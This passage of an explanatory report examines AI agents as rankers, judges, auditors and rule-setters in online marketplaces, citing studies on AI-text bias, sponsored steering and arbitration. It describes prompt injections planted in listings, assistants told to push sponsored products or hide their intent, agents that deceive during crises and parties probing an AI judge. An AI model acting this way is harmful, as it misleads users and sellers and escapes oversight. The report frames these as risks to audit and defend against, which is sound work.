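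| 10 unless the government finds a missed violation | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

Under the bounty, the thorough regulator deters everyone, so it finds no violations and loses money, and other regulators learn to be superficial. Under the second scheme, thoroughness is profitable if the government discovers more than 30% of missed violations, which is the price of thoroughness (3) divided by the payment (10). A government that can't discover that many has to increase the payment.

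Users can also put pressure on regulators. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models three groups that adapt to one another: users who decide whether to trust an AI system, developers who decide whether to make it safe, and regulators who decide whether to do their job properly. In the model, safe development depended on regulators having a reason to regulate well. Governments could provide that reason by rewarding good regulators, if the system was not too risky for users. Users could also provide it by trusting a system only when its regulator was effective, if regulating was not too expensive.

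The second remedy requires users to know how good a regulator is. Few shoppers could name the body that oversees a marketplace, but their agents could look up its record and avoid platforms with weak oversight. That would work only if the agents' providers had no stake in the platforms.

In *Do LLMs Trust AI Regulation?* (2025), Buscemi and colleagues gave the three roles to language models, in single and repeated games and with different assigned personalities. The models trusted less and cheated more than the equations predicted, and how much they trusted varied by model. Rewards for regulators helped when users trusted fully. Making trust conditional could weaken cooperation, although it had helped in the equations. How models play a described game is poor evidence of how people or public agencies behave. The result is more relevant to a market in which agents choose platforms for their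 users, because a rule that relies on cautious agents might work with some models but not others.

All these schemes need someone who can find violations without relying on reports from the platform or its regulator. A public authority could send test agents to shop under ordinary accounts, compare the offers they get with those that other shoppers see, and check a sample of deliveries. A platform that blocks every agent it does not control would block these test agents too, so official testers should have access regardless of how the wider dispute over access ends.

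## Letting an AI system rank and match

When a language model ranks hotels or matches travellers with them, its results are harder to check than a conventional ranking, where an inspector can ask for the formula and recompute a hotel's score. The model compares each hotel's description with the traveller's request, so it can recognise that "two minutes from the sand" suits someone who asked for a room near the sea. But the description can also contain a prompt injection, such as an instruction to put that hotel first. The results can also change when the developer updates the model, even if the platform and the hotels have changed nothing.

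### Three agents in one search

Nachimovsky and colleagues divide such a search among three agents. A query agent turns a person's need into search requests, a document agent writes or edits the pages, and a ranker agent puts them in order. In the traveller's case, these are her assistant, the hotel's copywriting tool and the booking site's ranker.

One experiment tested how document agents and rankers affect each other. It took pages from contests in which students had competed for rank, and had AI systems and simpler programs revise the same pages. The table shows how far the revised pages rose, as a share of the most they could have risen. A page that moves from fifth place to third out of five scores 2/4 = 0.5. The Gemma and Llama rankers are small language models that read one page at a time and estimate how relevant it is.

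| Who revised the page | Ranker that matches words | Gemma ranker | Llama ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Program that matches words | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Gemma | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Llama | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

Each automated editor gained most against a ranker of its own kind, so a hotel that finds out which model a platform uses could benefit from writing with the same one. The size of the gains is less certain, because the researchers chose the settings that worked best against each ranker, which gives the automated editors an advantage in the comparison with the students.

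Rankers also did slightly worse when the pages for a search included both human and AI writing. The language-model rankers' top results averaged 92.8 out of 100 for relevance on human pages, 91.3 on AI pages and 89.8 on a mixture. A platform that tests its ranker only on old, human-written listings will probably overestimate how well it works.

Prompt injections are a more direct threat, though Magentic Marketplace showed that some models resist them far better than others. Nachimovsky and colleagues suggest that a query agent could word its request in several ways and combine the search results, since many attacks target a single query. This would not stop an injected instruction that works for any query.

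### Preference for AI-written text

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, had AI models rewrite human passages without seeing the search queries, then let rankers choose from a mixture of both versions. Human reviewers checked 50 pairs from each of two collections and judged the versions equally relevant in at least 98% of cases. If H is a ranker's score on the human versions and A its score on the AI versions, the bias is

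(H − A) / ((H + A) / 2) × 100%

A negative bias score means that the ranker favours AI text. On questions about scientific claims, a neural ranker called Contriever put a relevant human passage first for 24% of queries and a relevant AI passage first for 31%, a bias of −25.5%. Another neural ranker, monoT5, had a bias of −67.3%. BM25, a standard formula that matches words, favoured human text by 23.9%.

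The bias mostly affects which of two equivalent passages comes first. Contriever's bias shrank to −5.5% when measured over the top five results. The bias would therefore affect an agent that takes the first result, but would hardly affect a traveller who reads the whole page.

Going back to word matching would make the top results worse. *Cocktail* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared rankers on 16 collections. Ten neural rankers had an average bias of −29.7%, but they scored 55.6 for the quality of the top result, compared with 48.8 for BM25, which matches words.

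Training seems to produce much of the bias. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested Contriever before and after training on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries paired with relevant passages. Its bias went from 19.9% in favour of human text to 25.5% in favour of AI text. People wrote those passages, so a ranker can come to favour AI text without being trained on any. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) suggests this happens because the passages marked as relevant share surface features with AI prose, and the ranker learns to score those features highly. If this is right, better training data could reduce the bias.

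Those rankers are much smaller than the models behind shopping assistants. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested five larger models, including GPT-4, on 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each model compared a human-written and an AI-written description of the same item and chose which option to recommend. It compared each pair in both orders. The table shows how often people and models chose the option that GPT-4 had described.

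| Item | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

The comparison with people matters because AI descriptions might simply be better. But only 13 research assistants took part, about six for each kind of item, so the human figures are rough. The film test is also harder to interpret than the others because the models wrote their summaries from the title and year alone, so the two versions may differ in facts as well as style. When GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries, people and models chose them about equally often.

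*Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025) objected that the models weren't told who had written what, so they may not have been reacting to AI authorship as such. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) accepted that the models may respond to a style, but argued that treating style as evidence that a product is better is still a mistake. A human-written hotel page loses bookings under either explanation. The distinction affects the remedy, though, because hiding authors' names from a ranker won't help if it reacts to their prose.

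All five models were released by the end of 2024, so applying these percentages to the assistants of late 2026 would require a new test.

### Whether models prefer their own writing

Laurito and colleagues used the same five models as writers and choosers. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used this to test whether each model especially favours its own text. The analysis splits the share of choices that go to the AI text into four parts:

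share = overall average + writer's effect + chooser's effect + γ

The writer's effect is how strongly all the models prefer one model's text, and the chooser's effect is how strongly one model prefers AI text in general. The last term, γ, applies only when the writer and chooser are the same model.

Across 21,828 choices, γ, the premium for a model's own writing, was 1.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from −0.8 to 4.6. Randomly reassigning which chooser counted as each writer's own model gave at least as large a value in 17 of 120 arrangements, so the result could easily be chance. The study would almost certainly have detected a premium of 5 points. By contrast, every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time. Żatuchin, whose company sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, discloses an interest in the question.

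This seems to contradict the large same-model advantage in Nachimovsky and colleagues' table. The results may differ because Nachimovsky and colleagues' document agents saw earlier rankings and revised pages to rise in them, whereas Laurito and colleagues' models wrote one description without tailoring it to a particular ranker. A model that doesn't prefer its own ordinary prose may still be good at predicting what a copy of itself will rank highly.

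Studies also give mixed results on whether AI judges favour answers from their own model or model family. Żatuchin cites work in which judges gave answers from their own model family an extra 3 to 12 points, but also a 2026 comparison by Yang and colleagues in which eight of 20 judges favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. A platform should therefore test its own ranker for this bias. Switching to another company's model may do little to change the general preference for AI text. Wu and colleagues, whom Żatuchin also cites, found that 79% to 84% of the rules describing which web content AI search engines prefer were common to Gemini, GPT and Claude.

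### How rankers and writers could come to share blind spots

Suppose two equally good hotels compete for 100 bookings, and an AI ranker decides where each one goes. If the owners write both descriptions themselves, each hotel gets 50. If one owner switches to AI and the ranker chooses that hotel 89% of the time, as in the product test, the split becomes 89 to 11. If the other owner then switches too, each hotel again gets 50, but now both pay for AI writing. Laurito and colleagues call this cost a "gate tax". It falls hardest on sellers who can't afford a good model or don't know they need one. Once both hotels have switched, no human-written pages remain, so an audit would find none losing out.

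The ranker and the writers might then also make the same mistakes. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 favoured AI-generated passages over retrieved ones even when the AI passages were wrong, partly because the generated passages resembled the question more closely. In Żatuchin's reanalysis of that study, the preference was about 15 points stronger when a model read a passage it had generated itself. Such a passage repeats the model's existing assumptions, so the preference may come from the content and not the style. A model that wrongly assumes every new hotel has step-free access could write this into a listing and later treat the listing as confirmation.

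Experiments support parts of this account. Rankers from 2024 and earlier favoured AI text, and Mordo and colleagues found that AI authors competing for rank wrote similar pages. But nobody has shown that sellers in a real market switch to AI because rankers favour its text, since sellers also switch to save time. The claim that errors would then build up across the market is conjecture. AI writing may also help customers, as the top pages in Mordo and colleagues' AI contest were better than those in the students' contest.

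A platform can weaken the loop by asking sellers for facts in fixed fields, such as the distance to the beach, and checking them. It can also rewrite all descriptions in one style before ranking them. Żatuchin describes work by Chen and colleagues in which restyling both answers cut AI judges' preference for their own by a third to a half. But the rewriting model could drop an important detail, so sellers should be able to see and correct the new version.

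### Whom the ranker works for

A personal assistant that reads 40 offers and shows its user three is also ranking them, and it may serve more than one party. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for model providers, advertisers and others whose aims can shape an agent without its user knowing.

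Providers already sell advertising around AI answers. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended advertisements to its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December. OpenAI began an advertising pilot in ChatGPT in January 2026, and it reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. A labelled advertisement beside an answer need not change the AI's shortlist of sellers, but a fee on completed sales, such as the one Meta plans for Muse, gives the provider a reason to favour sellers that pay it.

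The best evidence on how sponsorship affects people comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), in which 2,012 participants chose an eBook that they would receive. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so they were no better or worse on average. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. Others used a chatbot that either listed sponsored books first in neutral language or argued for them. In a second study, one chatbot labelled sponsored books and warned users about promotion, while another had instructions to hide its intent.

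*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* reports that active persuasion substantially increased how often people chose sponsored books, compared with ordinary search. But it found no significant sign that persuaded participants valued their books less when offered $1 in exchange. That is some reassurance about cheap books, but a $1 offer is a coarse test, and a traveller steered to a hotel that costs $40 more loses money even if she likes the room.

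Users may be able to resist some steering. *Just Ask for a Table* tested twelve models whose operator had instructed them to promote sponsored products, with 100 trials per model in each experiment. It reports that adding a request of about 30 tokens for a table defeated the sponsored recommendations. This is likely because a table puts prices and features side by side, which makes a worse offer easier to spot. Users still wouldn't see any offer that the assistant left out of the table.

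Companies' own checks can easily miss steering. *TourMart* (2026), which presents an audit tool for AI travel agents, criticises three common ones. A disclosure banner doesn't change the advice below it. Internal rules, such as not mentioning high-commission hotels first, can stop working when the model changes, and outsiders can't inspect them. Comparing two versions of a message by their bookings shows only whether people bought. Suppose each version leads to 40 bookings, but the first sends travellers to hotels that suit them and the second sends them to more expensive hotels with a higher commission. The two versions would score the same on bookings, and the second would score higher on revenue.

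A direct test of whether payment affects the shortlist is to keep the request and the offers the same and change only which hotel pays. If the shortlist changes more than it does between repeated runs with the same payer, payment caused the change. Outsiders can't usually change who pays, so a regulator would need the power to make the provider run this test. The test should also cover whole conversations, because an assistant can steer the traveller through the questions it asks. If it asks about sea views, which the sponsor has, and never about noise, the shortlist may accurately reflect the traveller's answers but leave out other things the traveller wants.

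### Checking an AI ranker

No single test finds all these faults, so a platform or an outside auditor should combine several.

| Step | Fault it reveals | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the offers | Choices that depend on position | A taste for certain wording, which is the same in every order |
| Paraphrase the text without changing the facts | A preference for AI prose or sales language | False claims, which survive paraphrasing |
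| Compare rankers built on different models | Quirks of one model or family | Tastes and errors that the models share |
| Change which offer is sponsored | The effect of payment on the shortlist | Steering that does not depend on who pays in the test |
| Repeat the tests after each update | New or stronger biases | Faults that were there all along |

As with paid placement, the auditor should report the results by position, because a model's tendency to choose the first offer can also hide a preference for AI text. In an example from Laurito and colleagues, a model takes the first item 80% of the time and chooses AI text in 90% of the remaining cases. If AI text comes first half the time, the model would appear to choose it only 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of the time. In the runs that Żatuchin could check, order determined the choice in between 8% and 84% of pairs. Llama 3.1 seemed to choose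 its own product descriptions about 20 percentage points less often than other models' text, but the gap almost vanished once Żatuchin removed those pairs.

Paraphrasing should go in both directions, with AI rewriting human listings and people rewriting AI ones. People should then check a sample to make sure the facts are unchanged, as Dai, Zhou and colleagues did. The auditor should also test versions with and without planted instructions, since a paraphrase may remove an instruction before the ranker sees it.

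Agreement between rankers is weak evidence that they are right. All five models that Laurito and colleagues tested preferred GPT-4's product descriptions, which people chose only 36% of the time. The auditor therefore needs to compare rankings with evidence from outside the models, such as blind choices by customers, refund rates or checks on what sellers delivered.

An audit after an update also needs a measure of how much results vary between runs of the same version. When Laurito and colleagues repeated the same test, the results typically differed by about 1 percentage point, but in one case the rate of choosing AI text went from 54% to 70%. Unusable answers in that case rose from 22 to 142 out of 500, which the percentages alone would not show. A platform should run its tests several times on the old version, record the unusable answers, and compare the new version's results with the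 old version's range.

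## Letting an AI system judge and regulate

A biased ranking system reduces a hotel's bookings. An AI judge or regulator can also freeze the hotel's account, rule against it in a dispute or change the fees it pays. The main reason to give an AI system these powers is that there may be too many agents, trading too fast, for people to review their trades. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose using AI systems as "preliminary judges" of other agents.

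One proposed plan has three tiers. In the first, AI systems watch the market, enforce basic rules and flag signs of fraud or instability. In the second, other AI systems can freeze a payment or an account while they gather evidence. In the third, people decide only the cases that are complex, new or high-stakes. The plan relies on records that nobody can alter without being detected.

AI judges could reduce the number of people needed to review cases. Suppose a marketplace handles a million agent purchases a day, 0.5% of them lead to a complaint or an alarm, and each case takes a person 15 minutes to review. Reviewing all 5,000 cases would take about 156 full-time staff. If AI judges settle 95% of them, eight people can handle the rest. But if the AI judges get 3% of their cases wrong, they will make about 140 bad decisions a day, and the people harmed will need someone to hear their appeals.

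An AI judge may also miss mistakes that its own model would have made. If agents make errors in a share *e* of transactions and the judge misses a share *m* of those errors, then *e* × *m* of all transactions contain undetected errors. If agents make errors in 10% of transactions and the judge misses 10% of those errors, the share is 1%. If the judge runs on the agents' own model and misses 60%, the share is 6%. Using a judge from another company may not fix this, since models from different companies preferred the same kinds of product descriptions when people did not.

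Another danger is that a judge has to read what the parties write, and each party can write to sway it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents invent facts, tend to agree with whoever is addressing them and can be manipulated. An overseer built on the same kind of model is likely to have the same weaknesses.

It is also unclear who is responsible for a bad decision. The cause could be the model, the software around it, faulty data, a malicious request, an attack by another agent, an interaction among agents or a failed safeguard. Tomašev and colleagues expect good records to make liability easier to settle, and suggest that the law treat a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much like a company. This would help a cheated hotel only if the group had assets to pay compensation.

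### Setting rules: simulated taxes

Researchers have tested AI rule-setters mostly on taxes, where economists have a formula to compare them with. In a 2001 paper, the economist Emmanuel Saez derived the best tax rate on an extra dollar at a given income:

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the weight society gives to extra income for people above that level, a describes the shape of the income distribution, and e measures how strongly earnings respond to taxes. If G is 0.4 and a is 1.5, the best rate is 62% when e is 0.25, but only 44% when e is 0.5. The best rate therefore depends heavily on e, which can change when the tax does. A system that learns from people's responses might do better than the formula.

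*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world in which agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. The agents learned by trial and error how to earn, while an AI planner learned what tax rates to set. The planner's taxes improved the balance between equality and productivity by 16% over the Saez tax formula.

The agents also learned to avoid tax by moving income between periods. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first $50 and 20% above that. Someone who earns $50 in each of two periods pays $50 in tax, but someone who earns $100 in one period and nothing in the other pays $35. The planner's taxes still performed well when agents did this.

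When paid human participants replaced the agents, the AI planner's taxes lost their 16% advantage and balanced equality and productivity about as well as the Saez taxes. However, they scored higher on a welfare measure that gives low earners more weight.

The advantage also shrank in simulations with more agents. In the 2021 version of *The AI Economist*, the planner raised total welfare by over 8% relative to Saez with four agents, but by only 2% with ten, so the advantage may not carry over to a market with thousands of traders. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the planner matched the Saez formula in a one-period economy where the formula gives the exact answer.

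In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), the language model Llama 3.1 played both the planner and 100 workers with biographies and skills based on US census data. The planner adjusted the seven federal income tax rates and saw how the workers responded.

| Tax rates | Welfare compared with actual US rates |
|---|---|
| Set by the language model | +93% |
| Found by a Saez-style search that started from the model's rates | +114% |

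The abstract reports that the planner did better than Saez solutions, but the Saez rates did better in the detailed comparisons, both here and in a simpler test with three tax brackets. The comparison is not entirely fair to the planner, because the search started from the planner's solution. However, *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a language-model planner beat Saez in a different simulation.

The 93% gain is also hard to interpret. Each worker's model judged whether the worker was satisfied with the taxes, and a mismatch of one tax bracket was enough to halve the worker's score. Changing a worker's judgment from dissatisfied to satisfied could therefore double that score. Much of the gain may have come from workers played by Llama approving of taxes set by Llama.

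In these experiments, people chose the goal and the tax brackets, and Karten and colleagues also limited each change to 20 percentage points. The goal needs to be chosen carefully. Karten and colleagues' measure divides each worker's utility by their pre-tax income, so a planner could in principle raise it by getting people to earn less. This does not seem to have happened, since pre-tax incomes stayed stable.

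Nobody applied the results to real taxpayers. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up to the first project, explicitly declines to endorse its AI policies for actual policymaking. A marketplace could likewise limit a planner to testing fees in simulation before its staff decide whether to adopt them.

### Auditing: a market for solar power

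An auditor has a narrower job than a planner because it checks decisions that another system has proposed. *SolarChain-Eval* (Ou, Xu and Zhang, 2026) tested an auditor in a simulated electricity market covering five Chinese cities. Every hour, a trained program chose three settings, including how much of the available supply to put into the trading pool. Some of the reported electricity exceeded what the solar panels could have produced. By backing this electricity, the program could create "artificial liquidity", which makes the market look more active than it is.

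A language model supervised the program as planner and auditor. As planner, it set limits for each day. As auditor, it reviewed an hour's settings only when a warning sign appeared: impossible generation, a supply shortage, high trading costs or an abrupt change in the settings. It could then approve or replace the settings. Ordinary code kept its replacements within permitted ranges.

The auditor reviewed 34% to 37% of hours and changed the settings in about 96% of those reviews. It made changes so often that it added little judgement to the warning signs, and a fixed rule that switched to cautious settings might have done as well. The table shows average artificial liquidity, in megawatt-hours, for three kinds of trained program.

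| | Without auditor | With auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Program penalised in training for backing false supply | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| No such penalty | 0.201 | 0.190 |

The penalty alone reduced artificial liquidity by 43%, and the auditor alone reduced it by about 6%. When the programs had already trained with the penalty, adding the auditor lowered artificial liquidity for one program and raised it for the other two. A platform that trains its own pricing or matching program should therefore correct the program's goal before it pays for an AI auditor.

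The clearest benefit was the log, which recorded each warning, the proposed settings, the replacement settings and the auditor's stated reason, so that a person can check them later. In one entry, the program proposed putting 93% of supply into the trading pool, and the auditor cut this to 20%, citing impossible generation. Ou and colleagues did not measure how often the auditor raised false alarms or missed real problems, and leave this for future work.

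People designed the warning signs, the program's goal and the permitted ranges, but did not review each intervention. The language model also set each day's risk thresholds, which helped determine how often it was called.

### Deciding disputes: arbitration

The American Arbitration Association launched a similar system, the AI Arbitrator, in November 2025. It handles two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can settle from documents alone. According to Travers Smith's *AI arbitrators*, the developers trained it on more than 1,500 past awards.

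Both parties must agree to use the tool. It summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties correct the summaries. It then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, edits and issues. The association's launch notice, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available* (2025), calls the parties the first level of human oversight. But the parties never see the draft award or the analysis of the issues, so they cannot correct errors in the tool's reasoning.

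People therefore still choose whether to take part, and they check the facts and make the final decision. How much the arbitrator decides depends on how often the arbitrator changes the draft. The association claims on its *AI Arbitrator* page that cases finish 20% to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less, but the page gives no error rate, appeal figures or count of changed drafts.

The savings figures also need caution. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides must consent. An American Arbitration Association (2025) leaflet gave almost the same figures in October 2025, before the tool launched, so they did not originally come from completed live cases.

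Bridget Mary McCormack, who led the association at the launch, argues in its article *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration's Future* that people already accept human decisions whose reasoning they cannot see. This is a fair argument against demanding perfect transparency only from AI. But a fault in a shared tool could affect every case it handles, whereas one arbitrator's blind spot affects only that arbitrator's cases.

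An award can be annulled if the arbitrator checks an AI tool's work too little. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award in which the arbitrator's AI tool had invented every legal citation. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. According to the Commercial Litigation Blog, the court held that arbitrators must decide the case and write the reasons themselves, because the parties chose a particular person to do so. The court did not ban arbitrators from using AI.

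The AI Arbitrator drafts those reasons, but its users agree to that in advance, so a court deciding whether an arbitrator broke the agreed procedure might treat it differently. US courts have yet to settle the issue. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a man challenged an award that he believed AI had drafted, but the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction (Mondaq's *From Algorithms to Awards*). In *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, Simson (2026) asks how anyone would detect too much reliance on AI if the award contained no obvious errors. One answer is to record the tool's draft and every edit, and let a reviewing court see both.

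### Who controls an AI regulator

In practice, an AI regulator answers to whoever can edit its instructions, replace its model or switch it off, whereas a human regulator answers to a government or board that can dismiss it. On a marketplace, the operator usually holds these powers over the AI regulator, and it earns money from the trades that the regulator oversees.

Small edits to an AI planner's prompt can greatly change its results. Karten and colleagues' planner normally reached 84.9% of the best welfare they had found, but only 63% when they removed the sentence telling it to settle on tax rates that had worked well. Someone could change a market's rules just as much by deleting one line from a prompt, without any public announcement. A platform should therefore treat such edits as rule changes by publishing them, recording who made them and getting approval from someone who does not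 profit from them.

Letting the agents choose their regulator does not solve the problem. Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers repeatedly voted each other into office, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. In an open market, a single owner of many agents could use their votes to do the same without needing an ally.

Parties can also learn to steer an AI judge. The American Arbitration Association sells a Resolution Simulator, built on the AI Arbitrator, that predicts how an arbitrator might decide a case from one side's submission. This can persuade people with weak cases to settle. But a party could also run ten versions of its argument and file the one that got the most favorable prediction, much as developers tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena. A platform that offers such a simulator could limit the number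 of runs per dispute or use a different model for the real decision.

### Fixed rules or open judgement

The alternative to a model's judgement is simple code that applies public rules, like the Oracle and Controller in *Institutional AI*. Code gives the same answer for the same facts, and an outsider can rerun it. Its output can't be changed by argument, though it can be changed by false data. But simple code can't assess whether "steps from the beach" fairly describes a hotel separated from the beach by a motorway.

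| Decision | Who should make it first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Has this room already gone to another guest? | Code | The booking record settles it |
| Did the agent exceed its signed spending limit? | Code | It only has to compare two numbers |
| Should the platform hold this payment for an hour? | Code, then a model | Speed matters and the delay does little harm |
| Is "steps from the beach" misleading? | A model, with appeal to a person | The answer depends on language and context |
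| Should late cancellations cost hotels more? | A person, with help from simulations | Somebody has to choose whose interests count |
| Should this owner lose access for good? | A person | A mistake could ruin a business |

Many disputes need both kinds of decision. A model can answer a narrow question, such as whether a listing misled guests about the beach, and quote the words it relied on. Code can then look up the refund in a public table. A persuasive party cannot win more than the table allows, even if the model accepts everything the party writes.

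### Proposals for whole systems of AI institutions

Some designs divide the powers of government among AI systems. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, objects to agents that plan a task, carry it out and judge the result themselves, and proposes three separate branches. One sets the rules of a task in contracts that software enforces, another does the work, and a third checks the result before anyone can act on it. Difficult cases go to a "Judicial DAO", an organisation that makes its decisions through blockchain software.

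Such a division could stop an agent from approving its own work. It would be less effective against shared errors if all three branches ran on the same model, because the checker might miss a mistake in the rules. Ruan cites a simulated economy in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises and built up wealth 234% faster than honest ones. This is evidence that agents need oversight, but it does not show that three branches would provide it. The paper's main example, a cross-border financial settlement, is a design for how the parts would fit together, not an experiment. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, whose digital token is part of the system.

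*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) starts from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory that every society has to obtain resources, pursue shared goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Dividing each task into the same four parts gives sixteen institutions, including ones for making laws, judging disputes and education. Ruan used public documents to score OpenClaw, a loose network of independently run agents, on 64 yes-or-no items, and found at most 19% of them in place.

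The score measures how far the network differs from Parsons's scheme. It doesn't test whether a market with all sixteen institutions would work better. Ruan accepts the serious objection that the theory assumes societies tend to hold together, while deceptive agents will try to get around institutions. Ruan replies that the scheme specifies what to build and doesn't predict that agents will obey, so the institutions need strong enforcement. A marketplace could still use the list to notice a missing function, such as appeals, without building all sixteen.

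In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) are wary of adding layers of AI controllers. They argue that algorithms already act as institutions because they set the rules for how people deal with one another, so each further automated layer leaves people less room to decide. They want people to define and record every agent's goals and to lead the audits, with authority spread across many bodies.

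The argument in this opinion piece is untested, as are Ruan's designs. Almeida and colleagues accept that manual checks cannot keep up with machines and that automated systems can support accountability, but they don't explain how human auditors would handle the volume. Auditors could check a sample, because the number of cases needed to estimate an error rate hardly grows with the size of the market.

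### When to hand over a decision

A platform or regulator should test an AI system separately for each function, because the system may be fit to hold a payment but not to ban a seller. Five conditions matter most.

1. **Reversibility.** Someone must be able to undo the decision before it does lasting harm. Releasing a held payment takes seconds. The Quebec award dated from August 2025, so the annulment took more than eight months, and the parties then had 60 days to choose a new arbitrator (Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026)).

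2. **Appeal to a person.** The reviewer should be able to reconsider both the facts and the reasoning, and should form a view before seeing the model's answer. Courts often offer much less. In the same case, the judge held that an arbitrator's error of law was not a reason to annul an award, according to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*. A platform therefore needs its own appeal process.

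3. **A measured error rate.** Appeals miss many errors, since people often let small losses go. Reviewers should instead decide a random sample of cases, including ones in which the system took no action. If they find no errors in 300 cases, the true rate is probably below 1%. The acceptable rate depends on the stakes. Suppose a human decision costs $15 and is wrong 2% of the time, while a model's costs $0.10 and is wrong 5% of the time. The model saves $14.90 per case but makes three more mistakes in every hundred, so it is worth using only if a mistake costs less than about $497. A dispute over a $180 room qualifies, but a ban that would cost a seller $20,000 does not.

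4. **Independence of the judge's model.** The judge should run on a different model from the agents it judges, but that alone is not enough. The platform should collect known errors from each model that agents use, mix them into ordinary cases and count how many the judge misses. If it misses far more of one model's errors, another judge or a person should take the cases involving that model.

5. **A fallback.** The platform has to keep working if an update breaks the judge or someone finds a prompt injection that controls it. Simple code can hold disputed payments for a fixed time while staff decide urgent cases. The platform should rehearse this by switching the judge off for an hour on an ordinary day, because staff who have not decided a case for months may be slow to take over.
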